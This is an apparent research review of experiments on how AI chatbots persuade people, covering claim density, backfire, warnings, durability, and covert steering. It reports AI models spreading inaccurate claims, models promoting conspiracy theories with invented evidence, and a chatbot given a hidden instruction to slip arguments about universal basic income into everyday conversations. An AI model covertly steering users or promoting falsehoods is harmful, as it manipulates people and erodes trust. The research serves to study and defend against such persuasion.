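Both sets of experiments link persuasion to the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, which researchers call claim density or information density. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-regarded techniques did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and shared experiences. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

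The contest with human experts produced a similar pattern. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

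Most of this evidence is correlational. Slowing the AI down changed the length, timing and content of its messages at once, and conversations with more claims also contain more words, though the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

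Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to argue back. This matters for backfire because people are supposed to harden their views by thinking up rebuttals, and someone who faces six new claims after each message they send may not get around to doing that.

In the 2026 contest, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

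The researchers in the 2025 study tested this directly by telling one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it more persuasive. Rand, a co-author, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." But the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how lying affects persuasion.

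An AI's falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of its persuasiveness. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't particularly help a propagandist, but they don't make the audience harder to persuade either.

### Does anyone move the wrong way?

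None of these averages shows a backfire. In the 2025 study, participants who initially disagreed with the AI's stance moved toward it by 15.2 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all participants. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the estimates were 26.5 pp and 15.9 pp. Opponents had more room to move, so their larger shifts don't show that they are more open-minded than other people.

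Costello and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to search for groups of people who responded differently to the treatment. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell in every subgroup it identified, by 6.6 to 20.5 points. Even among people who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their personal beliefs, the estimated decreases ranged from 4.5 to 17.7 points.

As in the earlier replications, these averages could still hide a minority who backfired. Subgroup analysis would find them only if they shared a trait the researchers measured. The AI models were also generally civil. Velez and Liu found signs of polarization only when they made their model insulting, which the researchers in these larger studies didn't try.

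DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran a tougher test by giving some people a partisan reason to resist. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

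Without any such message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the message and photograph, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of people who completely gave up the belief was 34% in the first case and 22% in the second.

In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more, as Taber and Lodge would have predicted from their theory of motivated reasoning. Arguing back weakened the persuasion, but these people still ended up closer to the AI's position on average.

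This experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, and it selected people who agreed with a mistaken belief, so some of the decline in both groups is probably regression to the mean. Regression would have to account for more than the whole 0.86-point drop to conceal a backfire, which seems unlikely. But the 28% could easily be too low. If regression accounted for 0.2 points of each decline, the real effects would be 1.00 and 0.66, a reduction of 34%.

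### Labels and warnings

If a claim of political bias reduces the effect by a quarter, a more neutral warning might reduce it too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning, a few sentences long, that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate and that the model may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and one on 15 other political questions, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (plus or minus about 11 percentage points), or about 2 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

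Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's accusation of partisan bias lowered it slightly.

That is a large benefit from something so easy to add, but participants read the warning right before the conversation. People might soon stop noticing a warning they see every day. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test whether the warning makes an AI less persuasive when it is correcting a false belief, though it probably does in some cases.

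Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to matter much less. Costello and colleagues (2024) told participants they were talking to an AI and still found large effects, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Even knowing the AI's purpose is only a partial defence. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but their views still shifted.

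### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The 2024 conspiracy study used AI to make people's beliefs more accurate, which raises the worry that the same method could make them less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory.

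The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and was about as effective: belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. There was no control group without a persuasive conversation, but the AI's side was assigned at random, so the gap of about 25 points between the two groups is a sound estimate of how much the side mattered.

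Truth had some advantage in the first experiment, since 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But participants thought the AI that promoted conspiracies gave stronger arguments and more new information. They may have liked it partly because it agreed with something they already half believed.

After the first experiment's conversations, the researchers told the people whom the AI had misled what it had done, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. People's openness to argument helps defenders as much as propagandists. If corrections backfired, the second conversation would have strengthened belief in the false claims.

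But these were nearly ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, addressed the specific falsehoods each person had read, and included an admission that the first AI had been deceptive. Someone who hears a conspiracy theory from a chatbot at home may never get any of that.

Developers can also intervene earlier. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the model's debunking remained about as effective (11.0 points). Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it still had nearly two-thirds of its usual effect, because it could present true but suspicious-looking facts without the context that would explain them. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a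 conversation may find few errors.

The fourth experiment tested newer models that had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but three of the four developers had not done so.

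Participants in that experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe. If the same holds for real posts, conspiracy theories that chatbots promote would spread from person to person less than the changes in belief suggest.

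### From opinions to actions

A shift in attitude on a 100-point scale matters politically only if it eventually changes what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

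These effects were only weakly related to changes in attitudes. In the first experiment, which covered 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the combinations that changed attitudes most were no better than the others at getting signatures (a correlation of 0.05). The correlation was also weak (0.18) across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies was the best for getting signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points.

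A moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed because there were so few conditions and their effects on signing were so similar. The comparison was also between versions of the conversation rather than between people, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. Even so, claim density seems to predict AI's effect on opinions but to predict its effect on behaviour poorly.

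Facts can still help if they concern the action itself. In the last of the experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI explained in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. It increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

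A signature or a few pence is very little to give, and the researchers in all these studies paid participants for their attention. Outside a survey, people can close the window, and Velez and colleagues found far smaller effects when a chatbot inserted its arguments during everyday use.

The petition experiments also suggest that persuasion and mobilization work on different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its sympathizers to act without changing anyone's mind, and a backfire effect among opponents would not prevent this.

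## How long does the change last?

Many false beliefs survive for years after journalists and officials have debunked them. In 2015, a decade after the Iraq experiment, a poll found that 42% of Americans still believed US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan cites the poll in his 2021 article. He argues that such beliefs persist because the effects of corrections fade and trusted politicians and media keep repeating the false claims, rather than because of the backfire effect, which once seemed to explain their persistence.

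His best example is the myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. When Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose immediately. By 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. If the release had backfired, belief in the myth would have grown as soon as the certificate came out.

The polls can't show whether people forgot about the certificate or were persuaded again by hearing the myth repeated, and Nyhan allows for both. If forgetting is the main cause, the effect of a chatbot's arguments should fade on any topic. If competing messages are the main cause, the effect should last longer on topics where nobody is arguing the other side.

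Nyhan also considers whether people give false answers in surveys just to cheer for their side. When researchers pay people for correct answers, belief in well-known political falsehoods drops only modestly, so he concludes that most of this belief is sincere. Corrections also often miss the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read an article that fact-checkers had examined on an untrustworthy website also saw the fact-check. For these reasons, he would rather discourage politicians and the media from promoting false claims than try to correct people afterward.

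### How fast human persuasion fades

Fact-checks provide the closest human benchmark. Coppock and colleagues tested them in eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 American election season and later resurveyed the participants. According to their *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, 48.9% of the effect on beliefs remained after one week. After more than two weeks the estimate was 34.3%, but the margin of error included zero.

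The original article had put these figures at 66% and 50%, and the errata withdraw its claim that the effect was still detectable after two weeks. The average also hides differences between issues. Coppock and colleagues followed six issues for more than two weeks, and only one correction still had a detectable effect. That correction addressed the claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of migrant children from their parents, and its effect had barely faded.

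The effects of political advertising seem to fade at least as fast. In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly varied when and how heavily the incumbent's campaign advertised on television in different parts of the state. The advertisements clearly shifted voters' preferences while they were running, but the effect had mostly disappeared about a week later.

Deep canvassing is the main counterexample, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that conversations can durably change political attitudes. In Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), canvassers in Florida held doorstep conversations of about ten minutes, encouraging voters to see things from a transgender person's point of view. Prejudice was still lower three months later. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told AI models to imitate deep canvassing, and it was one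 of the weaker strategies. But they measured attitudes right after the conversation, and a method that moves people less at first could still have a larger effect after a few months.

### What the AI follow-ups found

The table shows the main follow-ups of conversations in which the AI openly argued for something.

| Study | Aim of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
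|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Weaken a conspiracy belief | 2 months | 16.8 points | No detectable fading | Close to 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Win support for a policy stance (GPT-4o) | 1 month | About 10 pp | About 4 pp | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Win support for a policy stance (newer models) | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
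| Same study, human persuaders | The same | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp, not detectable | 5% |
| Same study, AI fundraising | Raise donations from a £1 bonus | About 4.5 months | 21 pence | Not detectable | Not measurable |

In the conspiracy study, average belief two months later was within 0.03 points of its level right after the conversation, give or take about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Costello and colleagues recalculated the effect as if all of them had returned to their original belief, and still found a drop of 12.7 points, roughly three-quarters of the immediate effect. Only the first of the paper's two experiments included follow-ups.

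Those figures predate the 2026 correction. *Science*, which published the study, had issued an expression of concern after the researchers found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The corrected data from Costello and colleagues include 748 people from the first experiment, and the accompanying summary still reports that the effect lasted two months. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two of their own experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

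Changes in policy attitudes faded much more. In the 2025 study, people had two chats with GPT-4o, and a month later 36% of the first chat's effect and 42% of the second's remained. Coppock and colleagues' fact-checks retained about the same share of their effect after about two weeks, though they measured beliefs rather than attitudes.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 (69%) rated them again, half of them at least ten months after the conversation. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 pp, though it could plausibly be from 0.4 to 3.3 pp. People were about equally likely to return whether they had talked to an AI or a human, so dropouts probably don't explain the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 pp over the humans. The researchers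 did not preregister this follow-up.

The small effect that remained after ten months suggests that the large initial effect was at least partly a real change. Participants who were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long.

It's less clear that an AI's influence lasts longer than a human's. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's influence to fade faster, because long, rapid messages give people less chance to think critically, and opinions formed without much thought tend to be less stable. They found no sign of this. But given the margins of error, the AI could have kept anywhere from 3% to 26% of its effect, and the human persuaders anywhere from 0% to 26%.

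In the fundraising follow-up, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect by then. The charity would still have had the money from the first round. An operator who wants a signature, a donation or a vote needs the effect to last only until the person acts, which may be minutes later.

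A much smaller study seems to show an effect that grew. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that covertly steered them, arguing for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later, when 47 people rated the acts again. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, among the 26 people with usable ratings.

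Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern, because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. For four other acts, the same people chatted about neutral topics instead, such as cats and dogs. But that comparison combines high and low initial ratings, so the downward and upward drifts largely cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the comparison ratings into high and low. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings of acts people had discussed with the steering chatbot had moved, which suggests a real short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, the high comparison ratings fell as well. People can probably remember a rating they gave five minutes ago but not one they gave two weeks ago, so regression might show up only at the follow-up and look like a growing effect. The chatbot had also shifted an overall index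 of how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but that effect was no longer detectable after two weeks.

### Do the policy figures fit together?

One way to compare follow-ups at different intervals is to convert them to half-lives. Suppose an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, as a radioactive substance does. If its half-life is *h*, the share left after a time *t* is

*R* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), which rearranges to *h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(1/*R*).

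If the change decays exponentially, having 36% left after 30 days means a half-life of about 20 days (30 × 0.693 / 1.022), and having 42% left means about 24 days. In the later study, the change fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over ten months. That leaves about 15% of the original change, which gives a half-life of 3.6 months.

These results differ widely. With a half-life of 24 days, an effect of 12.9 pp would shrink to about 0.002 pp in ten months, too small for any survey to detect. With a half-life of 3.6 months, about 82% of the effect would remain after one month, twice the share the 2025 study found. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the half-life would still be two months even if the true remaining effect was only 0.4 pp. Some participants returned after five months rather than ten, but that doesn't explain much of the gap either. If all of them had returned after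 five months, the half-life would still be about 1.8 months.

So either the fading slows down over time or the two studies measured different things. Slowing is plausible because some people might remember only that an argument impressed them, and forget even that within weeks, while others adopt a new view and keep it. If 15% of the effect were permanent and the other 85% had a half-life of 16 days, 38% would remain after one month and 15% after ten months, which fits both studies. But other curves would also fit two data points, including one where the last 15% fades very slowly instead of being permanent.

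The studies also differed in ways that could affect how long the change lasts. The later one used newer models, longer conversations (typically 14 minutes rather than nine) and only the ten policies that the debaters picked. Measuring the same people after a week, a month, three months and a year would show whether the fading slows.

Under any of these curves, the timing of a conversation matters a lot for an election. If a conversation moves someone 10 points, about 6 of those points will be gone a month later, and perhaps 8 or 9 by the following year. An operator who wanted votes would do best to concentrate conversations in the final days of the campaign, when opponents also have the least time to respond.

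### Why might conspiracy beliefs hold better?

Costello and colleagues found almost no loss after two months, whereas more than 80% of an effect would have gone by then at the rate implied by the one-month policy figures. Ethan Porter, a political scientist who studies disinformation, told Science in *AI chatbot shows promise in talking people out of conspiracy theories* (2024) that it stood out to him that the method "worked so well for so long".

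Fact-checks lost half their effect in a week, so a change in belief doesn't last just because the belief is factual. Changes to factual beliefs may still last longer than changes to opinions, because a single good piece of evidence can settle a question of fact. A person's attitude to a tax depends on many considerations, and their survey answer may reflect whichever ones come to mind that day.

Competing messages probably explain more. Someone who stops believing in an old conspiracy theory may not hear about it again for months, while news coverage and party politics keep reminding people of their side's views on taxes or immigration. Coppock and colleagues ran their fact-checks in the middle of an election campaign. Belief in the myth about Obama's birthplace, also a conspiracy theory, recovered within about a year while prominent people were promoting it.

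If this is right, AI conversations should have a less durable effect on conspiracy theories that politicians actively support. Costello and colleagues' data could be used to test this directly, by comparing how well the effect lasted for people who believed in 2020 election fraud and for people who believed in older, less actively promoted theories. However, dividing the 748 people by topic would leave some very small groups.

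The conversations may also have had a more lasting effect than a typical fact-check, because the AI responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief in 15 widely known conspiracy theories, most of which the conversation hadn't touched on, fell by about 3 points on average. Some people may therefore have become more skeptical of conspiracy theories in general, and a belief that changed along with several related ones could be harder to change back.

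The AI was also arguing for the truth, so someone who looks up the topic later will mostly find support for what it told them. If that helps the effect last, an AI that promotes conspiracy theories should have a shorter-lived influence than one that debunks them. Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories do not settle this, because the researchers rebutted the false claims soon after the conversations. Responsible researchers have to do this, so almost all the evidence for lasting change comes from AI that argues for the truth, which is the use that worries people least.

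### Would repeated conversations add up?

A voter may see a fact-check once, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day. If each conversation adds to what remains of the previous one's effect, the combined effect could become large even if the effect of each conversation fades.

Suppose each conversation moves a person by *d* points and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After the first conversation the total is *d*. After the second it is *d* + *rd*, after the third *d* + *rd* + *r*²*d*, and so on. The total approaches a ceiling of

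*d* / (1 − *r*).

If a person has one conversation a month, each conversation moves them 10 points, and 40% of the total shift remains by the next one, the shift just after each of the first four conversations would be 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points. It would level off at about 16.7 points just after each conversation and 6.7 just before the next. The person would stay several points from where they started for as long as the conversations continued, but the peak would never reach twice the effect of a single conversation.

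More frequent conversations give much larger numbers. With a half-life of 22 days, about 80% of the effect remains after a week, so weekly conversations would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.80) = 50 points. That would take someone from firm opposition to firm support, which is hard to believe, because a person who has already moved 20 points has less room to move and has already heard the strongest arguments. Also, if much of the fading happens in the first few days, less than 80% would remain after a week.

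The total depends heavily on how much of the effect is permanent. In the example above, where 15% was permanent, each conversation that shifted an opinion by 10 points would leave a lasting shift of 1.5 points. Twelve such conversations would leave 18 points, and more would keep adding to the shift until it reached the end of the scale. Over a year of regular use, the permanent part could matter more than the larger part that fades, even if it looks negligible after one conversation.

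All this assumes that a tenth conversation persuades as well as the first, which no follow-up of overt conversations has tested. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Repetition might persuade less than the formula predicts if people get bored or become suspicious of a chatbot that keeps returning to the same policy, or more if they come to trust the chatbot or its claims begin to sound familiar. Between conversations, people also hear opposing arguments, some of which may come from other chatbots.

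An operator might not need a full conversation each time to keep a change from fading. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports an experiment in which "accuracy reminders", meant to keep a correction accessible in people's minds, made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could easily do something similar by mentioning in passing a point the user had found convincing. But evidence that reminders preserve an effect doesn't show that further arguments would add to it, and in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of repeated stealth arguments moved people far less than one overt conversation did.

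## What happens when the AI argues during ordinary use?

In the overt experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to keep talking about it. Someone who opens a chatbot at home to plan dinner or fix a spreadsheet may never bring up politics. A company that wanted to persuade such users would have to make its chatbot raise the subject. Grok did this in May 2025 with its remarks about "white genocide", which were so out of place that a *New York Times* columnist was writing about them by 17 May. Velez and colleagues studied what a more careful operator could achieve and published their results in November 2026.

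### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In the summer of 2026, researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot the researchers had built. Like popular chatbots, it had web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring a document describing their preferences. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for using the chatbot on tasks such as planning a trip, so that it would be familiar before it started arguing.

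The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to slip in a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation. It was not to raise UBI in other conversations. A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

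Velez and colleagues picked UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians rarely talk about it, few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it connects to everyday topics such as work and bills. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it. A nonprofit chaired by Sam Altman has studied UBI as a response to job losses caused by AI.

Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

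| | Eight weeks of stealth argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical number of words about UBI in a conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
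| Rise in the feeling that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its margin of error runs from 0.00 to 0.07 SD, and it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the chatbot's side. The researchers committed to that test in advance. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect. The tenfold gap is therefore uncertain too, and could be fivefold or far larger.

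There was no sign of a backfire effect. People who had opposed UBI moved 0.057 SD toward it, and people who had supported it moved 0.022 SD away. The difference may simply reflect that the chatbot worked in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it. People with strong views responded about as much as people with weak ones.

### What the users noticed

The stealth group was a little more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. Its members were also less willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers paid participants for ten conversations a week, so the message count is poor evidence of loyalty to the chatbot.

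Overt argument was about ten times as persuasive as stealth argument and about twelve times as noticeable, so making the argument subtler reduced persuasion almost as much as it reduced suspicion. The comparison is rough because one group rated a chatbot it had used for weeks and the other rated a conversation it had just finished. But it suggests that a company can't persuade its users much more without their noticing just by being subtle.

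A company would probably lose some goodwill if its chatbot argued more openly. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from conversations in which the chatbot had covertly brought up UBI, and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the stealth replies 0.41 SD higher than the overt ones.

### Where does the tenfold gap come from?

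Part of the gap is a matter of delivery. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 pp. (This is less than 60% because in some conversations the chatbot mentioned UBI without clearly taking that side.) If the people who never heard the argument did not move at all, the effect on those who did is

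0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

The researchers' own estimate is 0.068 SD. Statisticians call this the complier effect, because it applies to the people who received the treatment as a result of being assigned to it. It splits the gap into two factors:

0.36 / 0.034 ≈ (0.068 / 0.034) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.

The factor of two comes from arguments that never arrived. The factor of five remains even among people who got the message.

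This calculation assumes that assignment changed attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If neutral mentions of UBI also moved people a little, the effect of the clear arguments was less than 0.068 SD, and the second factor is larger than five. The calculation also assumes that assignment to the stealth group didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. This second assumption is safe, since fewer than 1% of the other participants heard such an argument.

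The message was much weaker than the overt argument, probably more because people were busy with something else than because it was short. A remark about UBI at the end of some budgeting advice is easy to skip, and people who skip it won't raise objections for the chatbot to answer. The message was about a quarter of the length of the overt argument, but people who saw it did so nearly three times on average, so they may have read around 150 words about UBI in total, compared with about 212 in the overt conversation.

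An earlier test on the same platform supports this. For nine days in July, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to defend social media's effect on mental health to half of the participants and give the other half a balanced account. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with it, so the topic was certain to come up. Attitudes moved 0.17 SD toward the chatbot's side, five times the effect of the stealth arguments about UBI. A hidden instruction can evidently work if the conversation is about the subject it covers. The comparison isn't exact, because the topics differ and the researchers had not preregistered this test. The effect was mostly on views about harm and about what scientists think, and support for banning under-16s from social media did not detectably change.

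The social media effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, then to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD, and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks. Fading probably explains some of the UBI gap too, because the overt group answered questions right after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI a month earlier.

To examine this, Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. The complier effect in this group was 0.14 SD, two-fifths of the overt effect. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, it fell to 0.087 SD. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that fading accounts for a factor of two in the remaining fivefold gap and the weaker message for a factor of about 2.6. I would not rely on that split without a randomized test, because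 the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, people who discuss money with a chatbot the day before a survey may differ from other people, and the margin of error around 0.14 runs from about 0.04 to 0.24.

The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have compared the two methods after the same delay. They cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

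One result seems to count against the delivery explanation. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for UBI they would provide. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's views moved no further. But if each conversation added equally to the overall effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, which is probably too small for this experiment to detect.

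### How often do people discuss politics with chatbots?

UBI was a favourable choice of topic. On the researchers' platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work came up in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

Figures from a commercial chatbot are similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%.

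Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition of politics and data from April and May. Politics accounted for about half a percent of conversations, about the same as home furnishing, and only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, politics' share of conversations rose by about 20%.

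A topic can reach many users even if it comes up in only a small share of conversations. In the stealth experiment, the chatbot raised UBI in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, but over eight weeks those conversations reached 60% of the group's members. A topic that takes up one conversation in 200 could likewise reach a good share of regular users over a campaign.

Political use of AI also jumps on Election Day. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations that day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. The effect of an argument made that day has almost no time to fade before the person votes.

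The total number of political conversations is harder to estimate. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions to chatbots a week, from research that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned. That looks low. A Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots. If each of those roughly 130 million people had just one conversation a week, and 0.51% of the conversations were about elections, the total would already be about 660,000.

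### Campaign texts and influence operations

Some campaigns had chatbots text voters in 2026 because campaigns can't rely on voters to bring up politics first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a West Virginia Democrat who used such a chatbot despite being "personally pretty against AI".

Few voters reply to campaign texts from AI chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided in support of the liberal judge Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 of them, or 0.9%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political gave a similar figure, saying that 2.5 million texts had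 led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. The same report gives a response rate of 5% to 10%, which is consistent with the partner's numbers only if most replies don't become conversations or voters get several texts each.

CMOtech reports a 2% response rate for a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that got 1.7%. Most of these figures come from campaigns or from companies that sell the software, so they are unlikely to be too low.

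Human campaigners do somewhat better per attempt. In the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, the Working Families Party counted 25,605 conversations from about 661,000 attempts by volunteers and staff, by phone and on doorsteps (*WFP Memo*, 2025). That is nearly 4%, but each attempt takes a person's time.

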